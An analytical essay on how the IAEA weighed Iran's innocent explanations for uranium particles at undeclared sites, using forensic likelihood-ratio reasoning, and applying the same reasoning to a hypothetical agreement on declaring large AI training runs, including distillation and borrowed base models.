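In September 2018, a warehouse site in Tehran's Turquzabad district was publicly alleged to store nuclear material and equipment. The IAEA began watching the site by satellite and saw scraping and landscaping there from early November. In January 2019, Iran told the agency that the site had no undeclared material or activity. Inspectors took samples there on 22 February.

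The laboratories first found processed natural uranium whose composition suggested it came from uranium conversion. In further analysis of the same samples, they found slightly depleted uranium and LEU with measurable U-236. Some of the LEU particles contained up to 18% U-235.

Iran first suggested that the particles found at Turquzabad came from contamination. It said the site was a scrapyard that might have received equipment from declared nuclear sites. Iran said the uranium plant at Bandar Abbas had sold a piece of equipment once used at the Esfahan conversion facility, and that this might have ended up in the yard. Inspectors sampled both facilities and found that the uranium at Bandar Abbas commonly contained impurities that the Turquzabad particles lacked. In November 2020, the IAEA reported that Iran's explanation was not technically credible.

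This result is evidence against Bandar Abbas as the source, but weaker evidence against the idea that contaminated scrap brought uranium to the yard. Iran could plausibly have attributed the LEU to old centrifuge equipment sold as scrap. In September 2020 the IAEA had told Iran that the enriched and depleted particles resembled those from the imported centrifuge parts that Iran had blamed in 2003. Iran would still have had to explain why such equipment was at an undeclared site, and it did not offer this explanation. In 2025 the agency still had no assessment of where the LEU had come from.

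The IAEA had meanwhile traced some of the natural uranium to experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Iran made uranium metal there between 1995 and 2000 but did not declare the experiments until 2003. Almost all of the metal came from one foreign shipment of UF4 with an unusual share of U-236, which the shipping papers recorded and the IAEA later measured. The share of U-234 was also distinctive. In 2022 Iran moved 302.7 kg of metal and solid waste from the experiments to Esfahan and dissolved it, which let the agency take new samples. Some of the natural uranium at Turquzabad had the same distinctive shares of U-234 and U-236.

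The dissolving also exposed a gap in Iran's accounts. The tank at Esfahan held more uranium than the laboratory's metal and waste could have supplied, and the extra uranium had no measurable U-236, so it diluted the mixture. If the laboratory's uranium had a U-236 share of c and the mixture a share of m, then the added fraction is

1 − m / c.

For example, a mixture with 90% of the original U-236 share would be one-tenth added uranium. Iran replied that the vessels still contained material from earlier use, which it said was common at the plant. That accounts for the extra uranium, but it also means the laboratory's waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003. The IAEA said the shortfall was far larger than measurement error could explain.

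Iran denied any imbalance, pointing out that the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. But seals only show that nobody removed uranium after inspectors applied them, so the error could have been in the original declaration. Iran submitted corrected accounts in February 2024 and withdrew them that October.

### The sodium sulphate plant at Varamin

The IAEA believes Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant, used from 1999 to 2003 to process uranium ore and convert it into uranium oxide. Most of its buildings were gone by mid-2004. In January 2020 Iran refused to let inspectors take samples there, but it agreed that August, after talks with Grossi. Inspectors went in September and found processed natural uranium.

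Iran gave no explanation until March 2022, when it said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA replied that neither satellite images from 1999 to 2004 nor the samples supported this. Iran argued in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that a failure to find traces of sodium sulphate did not prove that nobody had made it. That is true, especially as the salt dissolves easily in water and 16 years had passed. But a sodium sulphate plant would not leave processed uranium behind, so Iran's explanation would not account for the particles even if it were correct.

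The IAEA also linked the two sites, assessing that 13 shipping containers of equipment and material, some of it heavily contaminated, had left Varamin and ended up at Turquzabad, where they stayed until 2018. Iran objected that the agency relied on a single poor-quality satellite image. The IAEA said samples from both sites supported the link, but it did not publish the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the particles matched.

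In November 2022 the Board told Iran to explain the particles credibly, give the current location of the material or contaminated equipment, and provide the documents and access that the agency needed. Iran has since said that all the containers were cut up for scrap and sent to a smelter, which it invited inspectors to visit. In April 2025 it showed them a video of how quickly such a container could be taken apart. The agency was willing to visit the smelter, but pointed out that this would not show where the uranium had come from or what had happened to the containers' contents. It judged from satellite images that some containers had probably left Turquzabad intact.

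### Miners' equipment at Marivan

Marivan lies near Abadeh, about 525 km south-east of Tehran, and consists of an explosives test area and a support area. From July 2019, immediately after it had told Iran the results from Turquzabad, the IAEA observed the demolition of buildings in the support area. Inspectors gained access at the end of August 2020 and found particles of depleted uranium in the support area.

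A year later Iran said that the support area had served a mine run by an organisation from another country, and that the area had been abandoned since the mine closed in 1994. The IAEA had satellite images that contradicted the claim of abandonment, and it asked the other country about the mine. That country replied in October 2021 that Iran's information contained nothing "indicating a link" between its work there and the uranium. In spring 2022 Iran suggested sabotage instead.

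In 2023, Iran again linked the particles to the mine but gave a more specific source. The National (2023) reports that Iran attributed them to "laboratory instruments and equipment" that miners had used, and said the other country had operated the mine in the 1960s and 1970s. The IAEA called this "a possible explanation" and said it had no further questions about the depleted uranium.

The explanation is plausible, because depleted uranium is a common shielding material for radioactive sources. In 2003 the IAEA had accepted shielded containers as a possible source of similar particles in Tehran. But the agency did not say that the miners' equipment was the likely source. In 2025 it noted that depleted uranium could also be used in explosively driven neutron sources, small devices that release neutrons to start the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency believes that Iran planned to make these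 devices at Marivan.

The agency accepted the miners' equipment as a possible source of the particles, but it still concludes that Iran carried out explosive tests at the site in 2003. Four of these used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, and the agency concludes that Iran was preparing to use neutron detectors in later tests. Iran said the bunkers in the test area had sheltered bomb disposal crews. The agency did not find this credible, because crews at a large outdoor range can stand further away. It considers the matter "no longer outstanding", which it distinguishes from "resolved".

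### A brief spike at Fordow

Iran accepted that its centrifuges at Fordow had made the suspicious uranium but denied that this was intentional. It had declared that two linked cascades, or chains, of advanced IR-6 centrifuges there would enrich uranium from 5% U-235 to 60%. On 21 January 2023, inspectors found the cascades connected in a way "substantially different" from the declared design, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Rudaw's *UN report* states that samples from the next day contained particles with up to 83.7% U-235, compared with the roughly 90% typically used in weapons.

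Iran told the agency that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred during a transition period. To see how this could happen, consider a cascade with ten stages, each of which multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by 1.4. In gas with 5% U-235 that ratio is about 0.053, so the top stage delivers

0.053 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 1.5,

which is 60% U-235. But the multiplier depends on how the operators run the machines. A centrifuge separates the isotopes more thoroughly when gas passes through it slowly, for instance while someone is changing a feed cylinder or adjusting valves after a new connection. If the multiplier rises to 1.58, the result is

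0.053 × 1.58¹⁰ ≈ 5.1,

or about 84%. These stage numbers are invented, but they show that a rise of 13% in the multiplier is enough.

A cascade holds little gas at any moment, so its enrichment can rise and fall quickly. The cylinder that collects the product mixes gas from a long period, so a short spike would barely change the enrichment of its contents. A particle forms when a little gas escapes and reacts with moisture in the air, and it keeps the enrichment the gas had at that moment. Swipe samples can therefore reveal a peak that can't be detected in the product.

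If Iran had deliberately enriched uranium to 84% for any length of time, one would expect a stockpile of it or feed missing from the accounts. According to Rudaw, the IAEA's findings suggested that Iran was not stockpiling uranium enriched above 60%. In May 2023 the agency closed the inquiry, saying that Iran's explanation was "not inconsistent" with the data it had reviewed, according to Liechtenstein's *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP* (2023). The agency had used the same phrase in 2011 about Syria's yellowcake.

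The data made a sustained campaign unlikely, but a short deliberate trial could have left the same particles as an accident. Iran's failure to declare the new connection weakened its case, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2023) treated the episode as a new safeguards issue. Still, the IAEA reached its verdict in about four months, compared with years for most of the other particles in Iran. Fordow was a declared plant under regular inspection, so the agency already had information about what went into and came out of the cascades.

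### How could anyone test a claim of planting?

Iran's claim about scrap from Bandar Abbas failed because inspectors could compare the uranium there with the dust at Turquzabad. A claim that saboteurs planted uranium is harder to test, because they could use any uranium they could get, so almost any type of particle would fit. Syria's suggestion that Israeli aircraft had scattered uranium over Dair Alzour was hard to test for the same reason.

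If the uranium was planted, someone must have obtained it, entered the site before the inspectors took their samples, and left it where the inspectors would find it. Camera footage, entry records, or testimony from a participant could support a claim of planting. So could the age of the uranium, if analysts could measure it in such small grains. Uranium found at Varamin but purified after 2004, for example, could not have come from the plant there, which closed in 2003. Uranium inside old drains or beneath undisturbed floors would count against planting, because an intruder could hardly have put it there without leaving signs.

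Iran first raised the possibility of sabotage at Turquzabad in March 2022, saying it had exhausted all other possibilities. In February 2019 inspectors had noticed an unusually large number of security cameras on a warehouse there, so the IAEA asked whether the cameras had recorded anything. Iran answered that the cameras went up only after the publicity about the site on 27 September 2018. The IAEA said open sources, including photographs in Iranian media, showed cameras there before that date. Iran denies that any such photographs exist and says the agency never showed it one. Publishing the photographs would settle that dispute.

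Even by Iran's account, the cameras were running for part of the time before the inspectors came. They could have missed an intruder who arrived before the end of September 2018, but then much of the dust the intruder left would have to have remained after the ground was scraped. Iran describes the scraping as a minor alteration that a tenant made before returning the property.

On 28 May 2025 Iran presented the results of an intelligence investigation. The investigation described a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, who had worked with people from at least three other countries and might have contaminated both Turquzabad and Varamin. Iran's evidence consisted of official documents in Persian, material from Western media and printouts of two emails. The IAEA found the explanation unsubstantiated and did not change its assessment. Iran's atomic energy organisation then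 publicly blamed Israel, according to Iran Daily's *Israel behind ‘sabotage, contamination’ in disputed sites*.

The accusation is not absurd, because Israel has attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran says that the IAEA's case rests on documents from Israel. If an informant could also have planted the uranium, finding it at the place the informant named is weaker confirmation of the tip. Evidence that the informant could not have arranged therefore matters most.

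Planting is hard to reconcile with commercial satellite images that show containers coming and going at Turquzabad from 2010, and with the demolition at Varamin, which took place 16 years before anyone sampled the site. It is even harder to reconcile with the isotopic match with the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. A saboteur would have needed uranium from the same foreign shipment, and the laboratory's declared stock had been under IAEA seal since 2003. An intelligence service might have obtained some from the original supplier or through a theft before that date. But it would have had to plant it by February 2019, more than three years before the dissolving at Esfahan gave the IAEA the samples for its comparison. Iran says it never received the information about this match, and the IAEA acknowledged in 2025 that it had told Iran only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply.

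Iran's own use of the sabotage claim is another reason to doubt it. In 2022 Iran suggested sabotage at all three undeclared sites, but by 2023 it attributed the particles at Marivan to miners' equipment. If the later explanation is right, the earlier one was wrong about Marivan. Iran seems to have inferred sabotage by ruling out the alternatives, which works only if undeclared nuclear work, one of those alternatives, has been ruled out.

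### The cases since June 2025

In its 2025 report the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, the site linked to the university's vacuum equipment, were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It believed Iran had kept material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It had no credible indication that such a programme was continuing. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

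Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after another critical Board resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of June but had no access to Iran's other declared facilities during the reporting period.

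For Turquzabad and Varamin, the more important loss of access came in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Since then the agency has been unable to make the kind of visits that produced the samples from the undeclared sites. It could still reanalyse old samples and compare them with material from declared facilities, which is how it found the match with the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. Since June 2025 it has lost most opportunities to collect new material for such comparisons. The attacks that month hit the Esfahan conversion facility but not the laboratory.

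The agency can no longer check an odd particle from Fordow against the plant's operation, as it did in 2023. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as UF6 on 13 June 2025, and a year later it could not say how much was left or where it was. The bombing may also have spread some of the declared uranium held at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. If inspectors return and find enriched particles nearby, Iran could plausibly offer the bombing as an innocent explanation, and the agency would need its older samples and records to test that.

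In June 2026 the IAEA still listed the questions about the undeclared sites as unresolved. Later that year, Murphy's account of the agency's investigations reported no progress in Iran.

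## How much weight should an innocent explanation get?

How much weight an innocent explanation deserves depends on how probable it makes the findings compared with rival explanations, not merely on whether it could be true. The IAEA has to make such comparisons, though its reports on Iran and Syria put no numbers on them. The agency accepts that it cannot obtain absolute proof and must draw "reasonable" inferences. Forensic scientists have the same problem in criminal cases, and their methods help show which inferences are reasonable.

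### Odds and likelihood ratios

The method has three parts. The prior odds express how probable one explanation is, relative to its rival, before anyone considers the new findings. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the findings are under each of the two. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the findings into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that inspectors start with odds of 1 to 4 that imported centrifuge parts brought HEU into a country, as against any other source. That is a probability of 20%. The laboratories then report findings that are eight times as likely if the parts were the source. The posterior odds are

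1/4 × 8 = 2,

or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

The likelihood ratio of 8 multiplies the odds a person started with by eight. Reading it to mean that the explanation is eight times as likely as its rival is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, suggests a standard warning against it for expert reports. On the same findings, a sceptic who started at 1 to 20 would end at 2 to 5, and someone who started at even odds would end at 8 to 1. People can therefore agree about every laboratory result and still disagree about what happened. Some of the dispute between Washington and Tehran over the HEU was probably of this kind.

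In a criminal trial, the expert assesses the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the judge or jury. The IAEA's staff do both, since they analyse the samples and also assess the state's explanation as a whole. This is hard to avoid, but outsiders often cannot tell how much of a conclusion comes from the samples and how much from the agency's other information.

ENFSI, a network of European forensic laboratories, tells experts in its 2015 guideline to base their probabilities on published data where possible and otherwise on documented experience. It also recommends trying different values to see how much the result changes. There is little published data on how uranium dust moves from a centrifuge part to a workbench, so any likelihood ratio for such a finding would be a rough estimate. The Forensic Science Regulator thinks a single observation is unlikely to yield a ratio above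 1,000 without a good data set. On ENFSI's scale, a ratio of 8 is only "weak support", though in the example it was enough to make an improbable explanation the more probable one.

*What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how well people understand likelihood ratios, reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics advocate this framework. But the review found that existing research does not settle how best to present the ratios.

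Analysts also have to decide whether they are comparing claims about the source of a trace or about the activity that left it, a distinction ENFSI draws. If two rare fibres on a victim match a suspect's jacket, the match may be good evidence that they came from the jacket. But if the alleged struggle should have left many fibres, finding only two may be evidence against the struggle. Similarly, the resemblance between the particles in Iran and those on Pakistani centrifuge parts was better evidence of where the uranium had been made than of how it had reached Iran.

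### A separate verdict for each group of particles

Suppose that inspectors in the same invented country also find a dense cluster of particles, all with similar enrichment, in one room. Because the parts probably brought in the other HEU, the inspectors start with odds of 2 to 1 that they brought in the cluster too. But such a cluster is ten times less likely if the parts were its source than if something else was. The odds for the cluster fall to

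2 × 1/10 = 1/5,

or 1 to 5. The other particles can keep their odds of 2 to 1, unless the cluster turns out to have a source that could explain them as well.

If the odds are 5 to 1 against the parts, the odds in favour of secret enrichment are lower than 5 to 1, because "something else" includes other innocent sources. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) describes how to handle several rival explanations by averaging the probability of the findings under each one, weighted by that explanation's prior probability. The table applies this method to the cluster, with rounded figures.

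| Source of the cluster | Probability before | Chance of leaving such a cluster | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported centrifuge parts | 67% | 2% | 17% |
| Other contaminated equipment | 17% | 30% | 63% |
| Undeclared enrichment | 17% | 10% | 21% |

The two rival sources, undeclared enrichment and other contaminated equipment, have equal weight, so their average chance of leaving the cluster is 20%, compared with 2% for the parts. The state's explanation is now improbable, but the probability of undeclared enrichment has risen only from 17% to 21%. Most of the probability that the state's explanation lost has gone to other contaminated equipment.

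If the inspectors had overlooked that possibility and given its share to undeclared enrichment, they would have put the probability of enrichment at about 71%. ENFSI warns that a likelihood ratio compares only the explanations the expert considered, and that all of them may be false. The 36% uranium at Kalaye Electric is a real example, because evidence that it had not come from the P-1 parts did not show that Iran had made it.

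The IAEA was right to judge the highly enriched and low-enriched uranium separately in 2005, because a single verdict on all the contamination would have hidden the differences between them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Two findings can be multiplied together only if the second still tells the inspectors something once they know the first. The general rule for findings A and B is

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A.

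A rotor built from contaminated parts will be contaminated wherever the particles came from, so the two findings are not independent evidence. Suppose particles on imported parts give a likelihood ratio of 8, and particles on rotors built from those parts would also give 8 if inspectors had found them first. If the rotors add a ratio of only 1.25 once inspectors know about the parts, the combined ratio is 10, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 2.5:1. Multiplying 8 by 8, as if the findings were independent, would give a ratio of 64 and odds of 16:1.

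Iran's 54% particles raise this problem, because many of them were on imported parts and on rotors assembled from those parts. The roughly 300 samples that inspectors had taken by November 2004 were not 300 independent tests either, since several cloths from one workshop may all have picked up dust from the same machine.

Double-counting can also make the case against a state look too strong. In 2004 the IAEA listed the difference in contamination between Natanz and Kalaye as one reason for doubt and the concentration of uranium enriched to 36% at Kalaye as another. These reasons overlap, since a large amount of that uranium at Kalaye would by itself make the two sites differ. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that investigators and juries may not notice such overlaps, so an expert should point them out.

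### What do the IAEA's verdicts mean?

The IAEA's reports attach no numbers to phrases such as "not inconsistent", "on balance" and "low probability", so readers have to infer their strength.

When the agency calls an explanation "not inconsistent" with its findings, it claims only that the findings could have occurred if the explanation were true. Findings support an explanation only if they are more likely under it than under its rivals. Suppose that the findings have a 30% chance of occurring if a state's explanation is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the findings count against the explanation even though they are not inconsistent with it.

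Forensic scientists have come to distrust similar wording. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts who have only one side's account not to call their findings "consistent with" it, because the findings may also fit the other side's. *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, a primer for lawyers by Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, describes "match and consistent with" as undefined and easy to misinterpret, and adds that ambiguous conclusions have contributed to miscarriages of justice.

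*Take Two* (Squassoni and Gerami, 2008) reports that by early 2008 the IAEA had judged Iran's answers "consistent" or "not inconsistent" with its information on all but two issues. In Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hints At Pre-2003 Bomb Program* (2008), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis suggested that "not inconsistent" meant that Iran's story about the contaminated university equipment was coherent, but that the agency remained very suspicious of the research centre linked to the equipment.

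That is a plausible reading of the university case, but the phrase does not always signal suspicion or thin evidence. In November 2007 the IAEA used it for an early phase of Iran's centrifuge work after interviewing members of the supply network, checking Iranian documents and collecting information about purchases. The IAEA also used it for the Homs yellowcake and the enrichment spike at Fordow. Readers cannot judge the strength of the verdict from the phrase alone, because it depends on which tests the explanation had to pass.

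"Possible explanation", the phrase that the IAEA (2025) used for the miners' equipment at Marivan, commits it to even less.

The statement that evidence "tends, on balance, to support" an explanation is stronger, because it implies that the likelihood ratio for the evidence as a whole is above 1. It doesn't specify how far above 1, and the explanation may still be improbable. If the prior odds for Iran's explanation were 1 to 4, a ratio of 2 would raise them to 1 to 2, and the explanation would still be more likely false than true.

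When the IAEA gave a "low probability" to Syria's claim that the uranium particles came from Israeli missiles, it was in effect stating posterior odds, which depend on how likely it thought the claim was beforehand as well as on the particles. ENFSI tells forensic experts not to make such statements in evaluative reports. The IAEA has more reason to make them, since assessing explanations is part of its job, but it could state the strength of the particle evidence separately. Calling one explanation improbable also does not make any particular alternative probable, so the agency could do so without knowing where the particles came from.

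### Who has to prove the explanation?

John Carlson of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation argues in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that when a state fails to declare nuclear material, the starting presumption is that the failure may be part of an attempt to divert material to weapons, and the state has to satisfy the IAEA that it is not. This seems fair, since the state usually has the shipping papers, the equipment and the witnesses.

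The burden does not allow the IAEA to assume the worst. Carlson writes that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board cannot infer diversion just from not knowing what the material was for. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the IAEA has to investigate it seriously. Carlson also points to South Korea in 2004 and Egypt from 2005 to 2008. The Board considered their failures to declare material or activities very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Poor training and weak regulation had contributed to the failures in both countries.

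The legal scholar Daniel Joyner thinks the IAEA has asked Iran to prove too much. In *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2012), he argues that the agency may lawfully assess only whether Iran has diverted declared material, and that by this standard Iran was in full compliance. If he is right, the IAEA would have little basis for demanding an explanation of particles from undeclared material. The former US official Christopher Ford disagreed in *IAEA Legal Standards*, an exchange with Joyner. He argued that further international demands on Iran gave the agency additional authority, and said he saw no evidence that it had applied the standards improperly.

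Carlson's reading is more convincing than Joyner's because the safeguards agreement also covers undeclared material. On Joyner's reading, a state could escape scrutiny by declaring nothing.

Other critics have found the IAEA too lenient. The United States, European governments and Japan criticised the 2007 work plan, under which the agency settled several of its questions about Iran. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some accounts say their reaction prompted Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, to walk out of the Board meeting. Yukiya Amano, Japan's ambassador at the time, succeeded ElBaradei in 2009.

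Part of the disagreement arises because the Board may have to answer two questions, whether the state diverted material to weapons and whether the IAEA can verify that it did not. In the invented example, the probability that undeclared enrichment produced the cluster was about 21%. That is too low to conclude that the state enriched the uranium, but too high to give other countries much assurance. The Board could reasonably refuse either to accuse the state of enrichment or to clear it. Alvira (2026) similarly argues in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme, though it does oblige the state to restore confidence.

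The IAEA also has to weigh the accusers' evidence, even though the state bears the burden. In a note that the IAEA circulated in June 2025, Iran complained that the agency relied on unauthenticated documents from Israel. This concern is fair, because the possibility that an adversary forged a document moves its likelihood ratio closer to 1. But it does not apply to evidence the agency gathered itself, such as the isotopic match between Turquzabad and the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory.

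Iran also objected that the agency had reopened matters the Board closed in 2015. The Board's decision gave Iran some reason to expect them to stay closed, but new evidence can change how likely an explanation is, even one the agency has already accepted. ENFSI requires forensic reports to warn that new information may change their conclusions, and a similar warning in the IAEA's verdicts would make later revisions less surprising.

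### Refused access and military secrets

A state hiding nuclear work has a reason to keep inspectors out, but so does a state hiding missiles. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent state would refuse in the same position. If a guilty state would refuse access to a military site 90% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time, a refusal is only 1.5 times as likely from the guilty state.

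Now suppose the IAEA offers to protect the secrets, for example by letting the state cover equipment or limit photographs. If a guilty state would still refuse 80% of the time but an innocent one only 20%, the ratio rises to 4. Refusing such an offer, as Syria did at Dair Alzour, is more incriminating than refusing the original request. Syria also had little reason to cite secrecy over the missile fragments, since any secrets in them were Israel's.

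Refusal may also reveal that a state is hiding something without revealing what, as Iran's refusal at Kalaye did.

A missing sample should not count as a bad result either. When someone denies a forensic expert access to relevant items, the Forensic Science Regulator asks the expert to explain how this limits the conclusions, and warns that a partial set of samples may be biased. If a state lets the IAEA sample only the rooms the state has chosen, the samples may be biased in the same way, and clean results from those rooms deserve little weight.

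The Board can penalise a state for obstruction without first deciding whether the obstruction points to a weapons programme. Carlson argues that a state breaches its safeguards agreement if it prevents the IAEA from doing its work, whether or not anyone can show diversion. He allows exceptions, such as for a serious safety problem, but the state must then try in good faith to find another way to meet the agency's needs.

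### Trust after false statements

A state's false statement should reduce the weight of its later assurances, but not the weight of physical evidence. If a state would deny secret enrichment whether or not it had happened, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the IAEA can ignore it. Uranium on a part from another country remains evidence even if the state lied about where it bought the part.

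False statements can also lower the prior odds, because a state that has hidden one activity is more likely to be hiding another. Suppose they halve the prior odds of imported contamination from 1:4 to 1:8. Findings with a likelihood ratio of 8 would then raise the odds only to 1:1, compared with 2:1 for a more honest state. To reach 2:1, the state would need findings with a ratio of 16. The IAEA should therefore demand stronger evidence from a state that has lied before, but it can still accept a new explanation if the evidence is strong enough.

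The agency took roughly this approach to Iran's uranium conversion work. Iran had repeatedly denied testing the more complex chemical steps with uranium, then admitted in October 2003 that it had carried out practically all of the important ones. It said it had based its conversion plant at Esfahan on a foreign supplier's designs and its own small experiments. In November 2004 the IAEA reported that its experts had examined some of the design documents and found this account credible. Inspectors also found the equipment from the experiments in very good condition and apparently little used, as one would expect if the experiments had been small.

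Iran also changed its explanation for wanting to make uranium metal at Esfahan. In July 2003 it cited shielding and uncertainty about which type of reactor it would build. In October it said the metal was also for its laser enrichment programme, which it had previously concealed. The IAEA found the later reason credible, partly because the laser programme gave the metal an identifiable use. A revised account can be more believable than the original if it includes a damaging admission and explains facts that the original did not.

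Repeatedly revising an explanation impedes an investigation even when the final version is true. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the IAEA's warning that "inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations" seriously obstruct its work. Checking each false account takes inspections and laboratory time, and meanwhile buildings change and evidence disappears. In its June 2025 resolution, the IAEA Board criticised Iran for repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations and, separately, for sanitising locations. Those criticisms can remain valid even if one of the remaining particles turns out to have an innocent source.

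## When would distillation or a borrowed base model be an innocent explanation?

Distillation or a borrowed base model would clear an AI developer of hiding a large training run if somebody else trained the original model and that model could account for the new one's abilities. A borrowed base model can replace almost all the training a developer would otherwise need, while distillation probably replaces less. Better algorithms could also explain how a developer built a capable model with so little training. But even if the developer did borrow, it would still have a powerful model, and the borrowing itself would break some proposed rules.

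### A hypothetical dispute

Suppose an international agreement requires AI developers to declare every large training run. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The size of a run is measured by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A developer releases a model that performs as well as models trained with 75 times the compute the developer declared, and inspectors suspect an undeclared run.

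The developer replies that the abilities came from elsewhere. It may say it started from another developer's base model, which had already completed the long, costly main stage of training, and trained it only a little further. Or it may say it used distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

This dispute is hypothetical because no agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted agreements under which it could arise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training above a fixed amount of compute. They would rather limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

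Like a uranium particle outside the declared inventory, the gap between a model's ability and its declared compute needs an explanation but doesn't identify one. The gap is less precise evidence, though, because a laboratory can measure a particle's enrichment directly, while inspectors would have to estimate how much compute a model should have needed by comparing it with other models.

### How much training can borrowing replace?

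A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are roughly the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

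Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the developer instead borrows a base model of that size and trains it on another 200 billion tokens, its own share is

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

The first number is 75 times the second, so a borrowed base could explain the whole gap.

A hidden training run could also explain it. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its top speed, so 2,100 of them could do the full training in 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10,000 such chips, so inspectors could not rule out a hidden run just because nobody had spotted the data centre.

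A borrowed base model explains only the abilities it already had, plus whatever fine-tuning (further training on selected data) added. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, write that fine-tuning usually does little for a model's general abilities. They put the gain at about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and in the example fine-tuning reaches only 1.3% of that compute. But Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, reports cases where fairly little fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. Both could be right, since a little training can greatly improve a model at one kind of task without making it much better at others.

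The developer should therefore be able to name a base model that it could have obtained at the time and that was already nearly as good as the new model across many tasks. If the new model is far better than every base model then available to the developer, borrowing is at most part of the explanation. If there is a plausible candidate, a lineage test, which looks for signs that one model's weights descend from another's, might confirm that the developer used it.

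The sum for distillation has two parts, because the teacher has to write the text before the student can learn from it. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter per token, as the teacher's weights don't change. Suppose that a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes 1.5 trillion tokens, and that a new student with 100 billion parameters learns from them:

- teacher's writing: 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²⁴
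- student's training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²³

The student's training takes a tenth of the 9 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train on ordinary text, assuming each token from the teacher is worth ten ordinary ones. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider a saving of up to roughly tenfold when a developer reuses a model, though they add that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure this saving. Including the operations the teacher uses to write its text brings the total to 2.4 × 10²⁴ and reduces the saving to less than fourfold.

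Distillation into a new model would therefore leave much of a 75-fold gap unexplained, since even a tenfold saving leaves a factor of 7.5. The developer could account for the rest by combining methods, for instance by training a borrowed base model on a teacher model's text.

Whether either explanation is innocent also depends on who trained the source model. A developer could secretly train a large teacher model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one. Its claim of distillation would be true, but it would still have hidden a training run. Similarly, Iran's explanation that the uranium particles came from contaminated centrifuge parts would have been true but not innocent if the parts had come from a secret plant in Iran.

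### Could better algorithms explain the gap?

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score and modelled it as

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where b rises as algorithms and data improve. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, while k was about 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

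exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. At that rate, progress would close a 75-fold gap in about 2.4 years.

This estimate is very uncertain. It relies on three families of Llama models for k, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Progress would close the gap in 1.1 years at the 50-fold rate, but would take almost four years at threefold, the older estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses.

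The models' release dates also matter. If the developer's model matches one that is two and a half years older, ordinary progress may explain the gap. If it matches one released the same month, the developer would need private methods more than two years ahead of everyone else's. That is possible but much less likely, so borrowing or a hidden training run would be a better explanation.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they calculated this rate, because compute from other sources can distort the link between a model's own training and its abilities. Inspectors would find this harder because they would not know which models to exclude.

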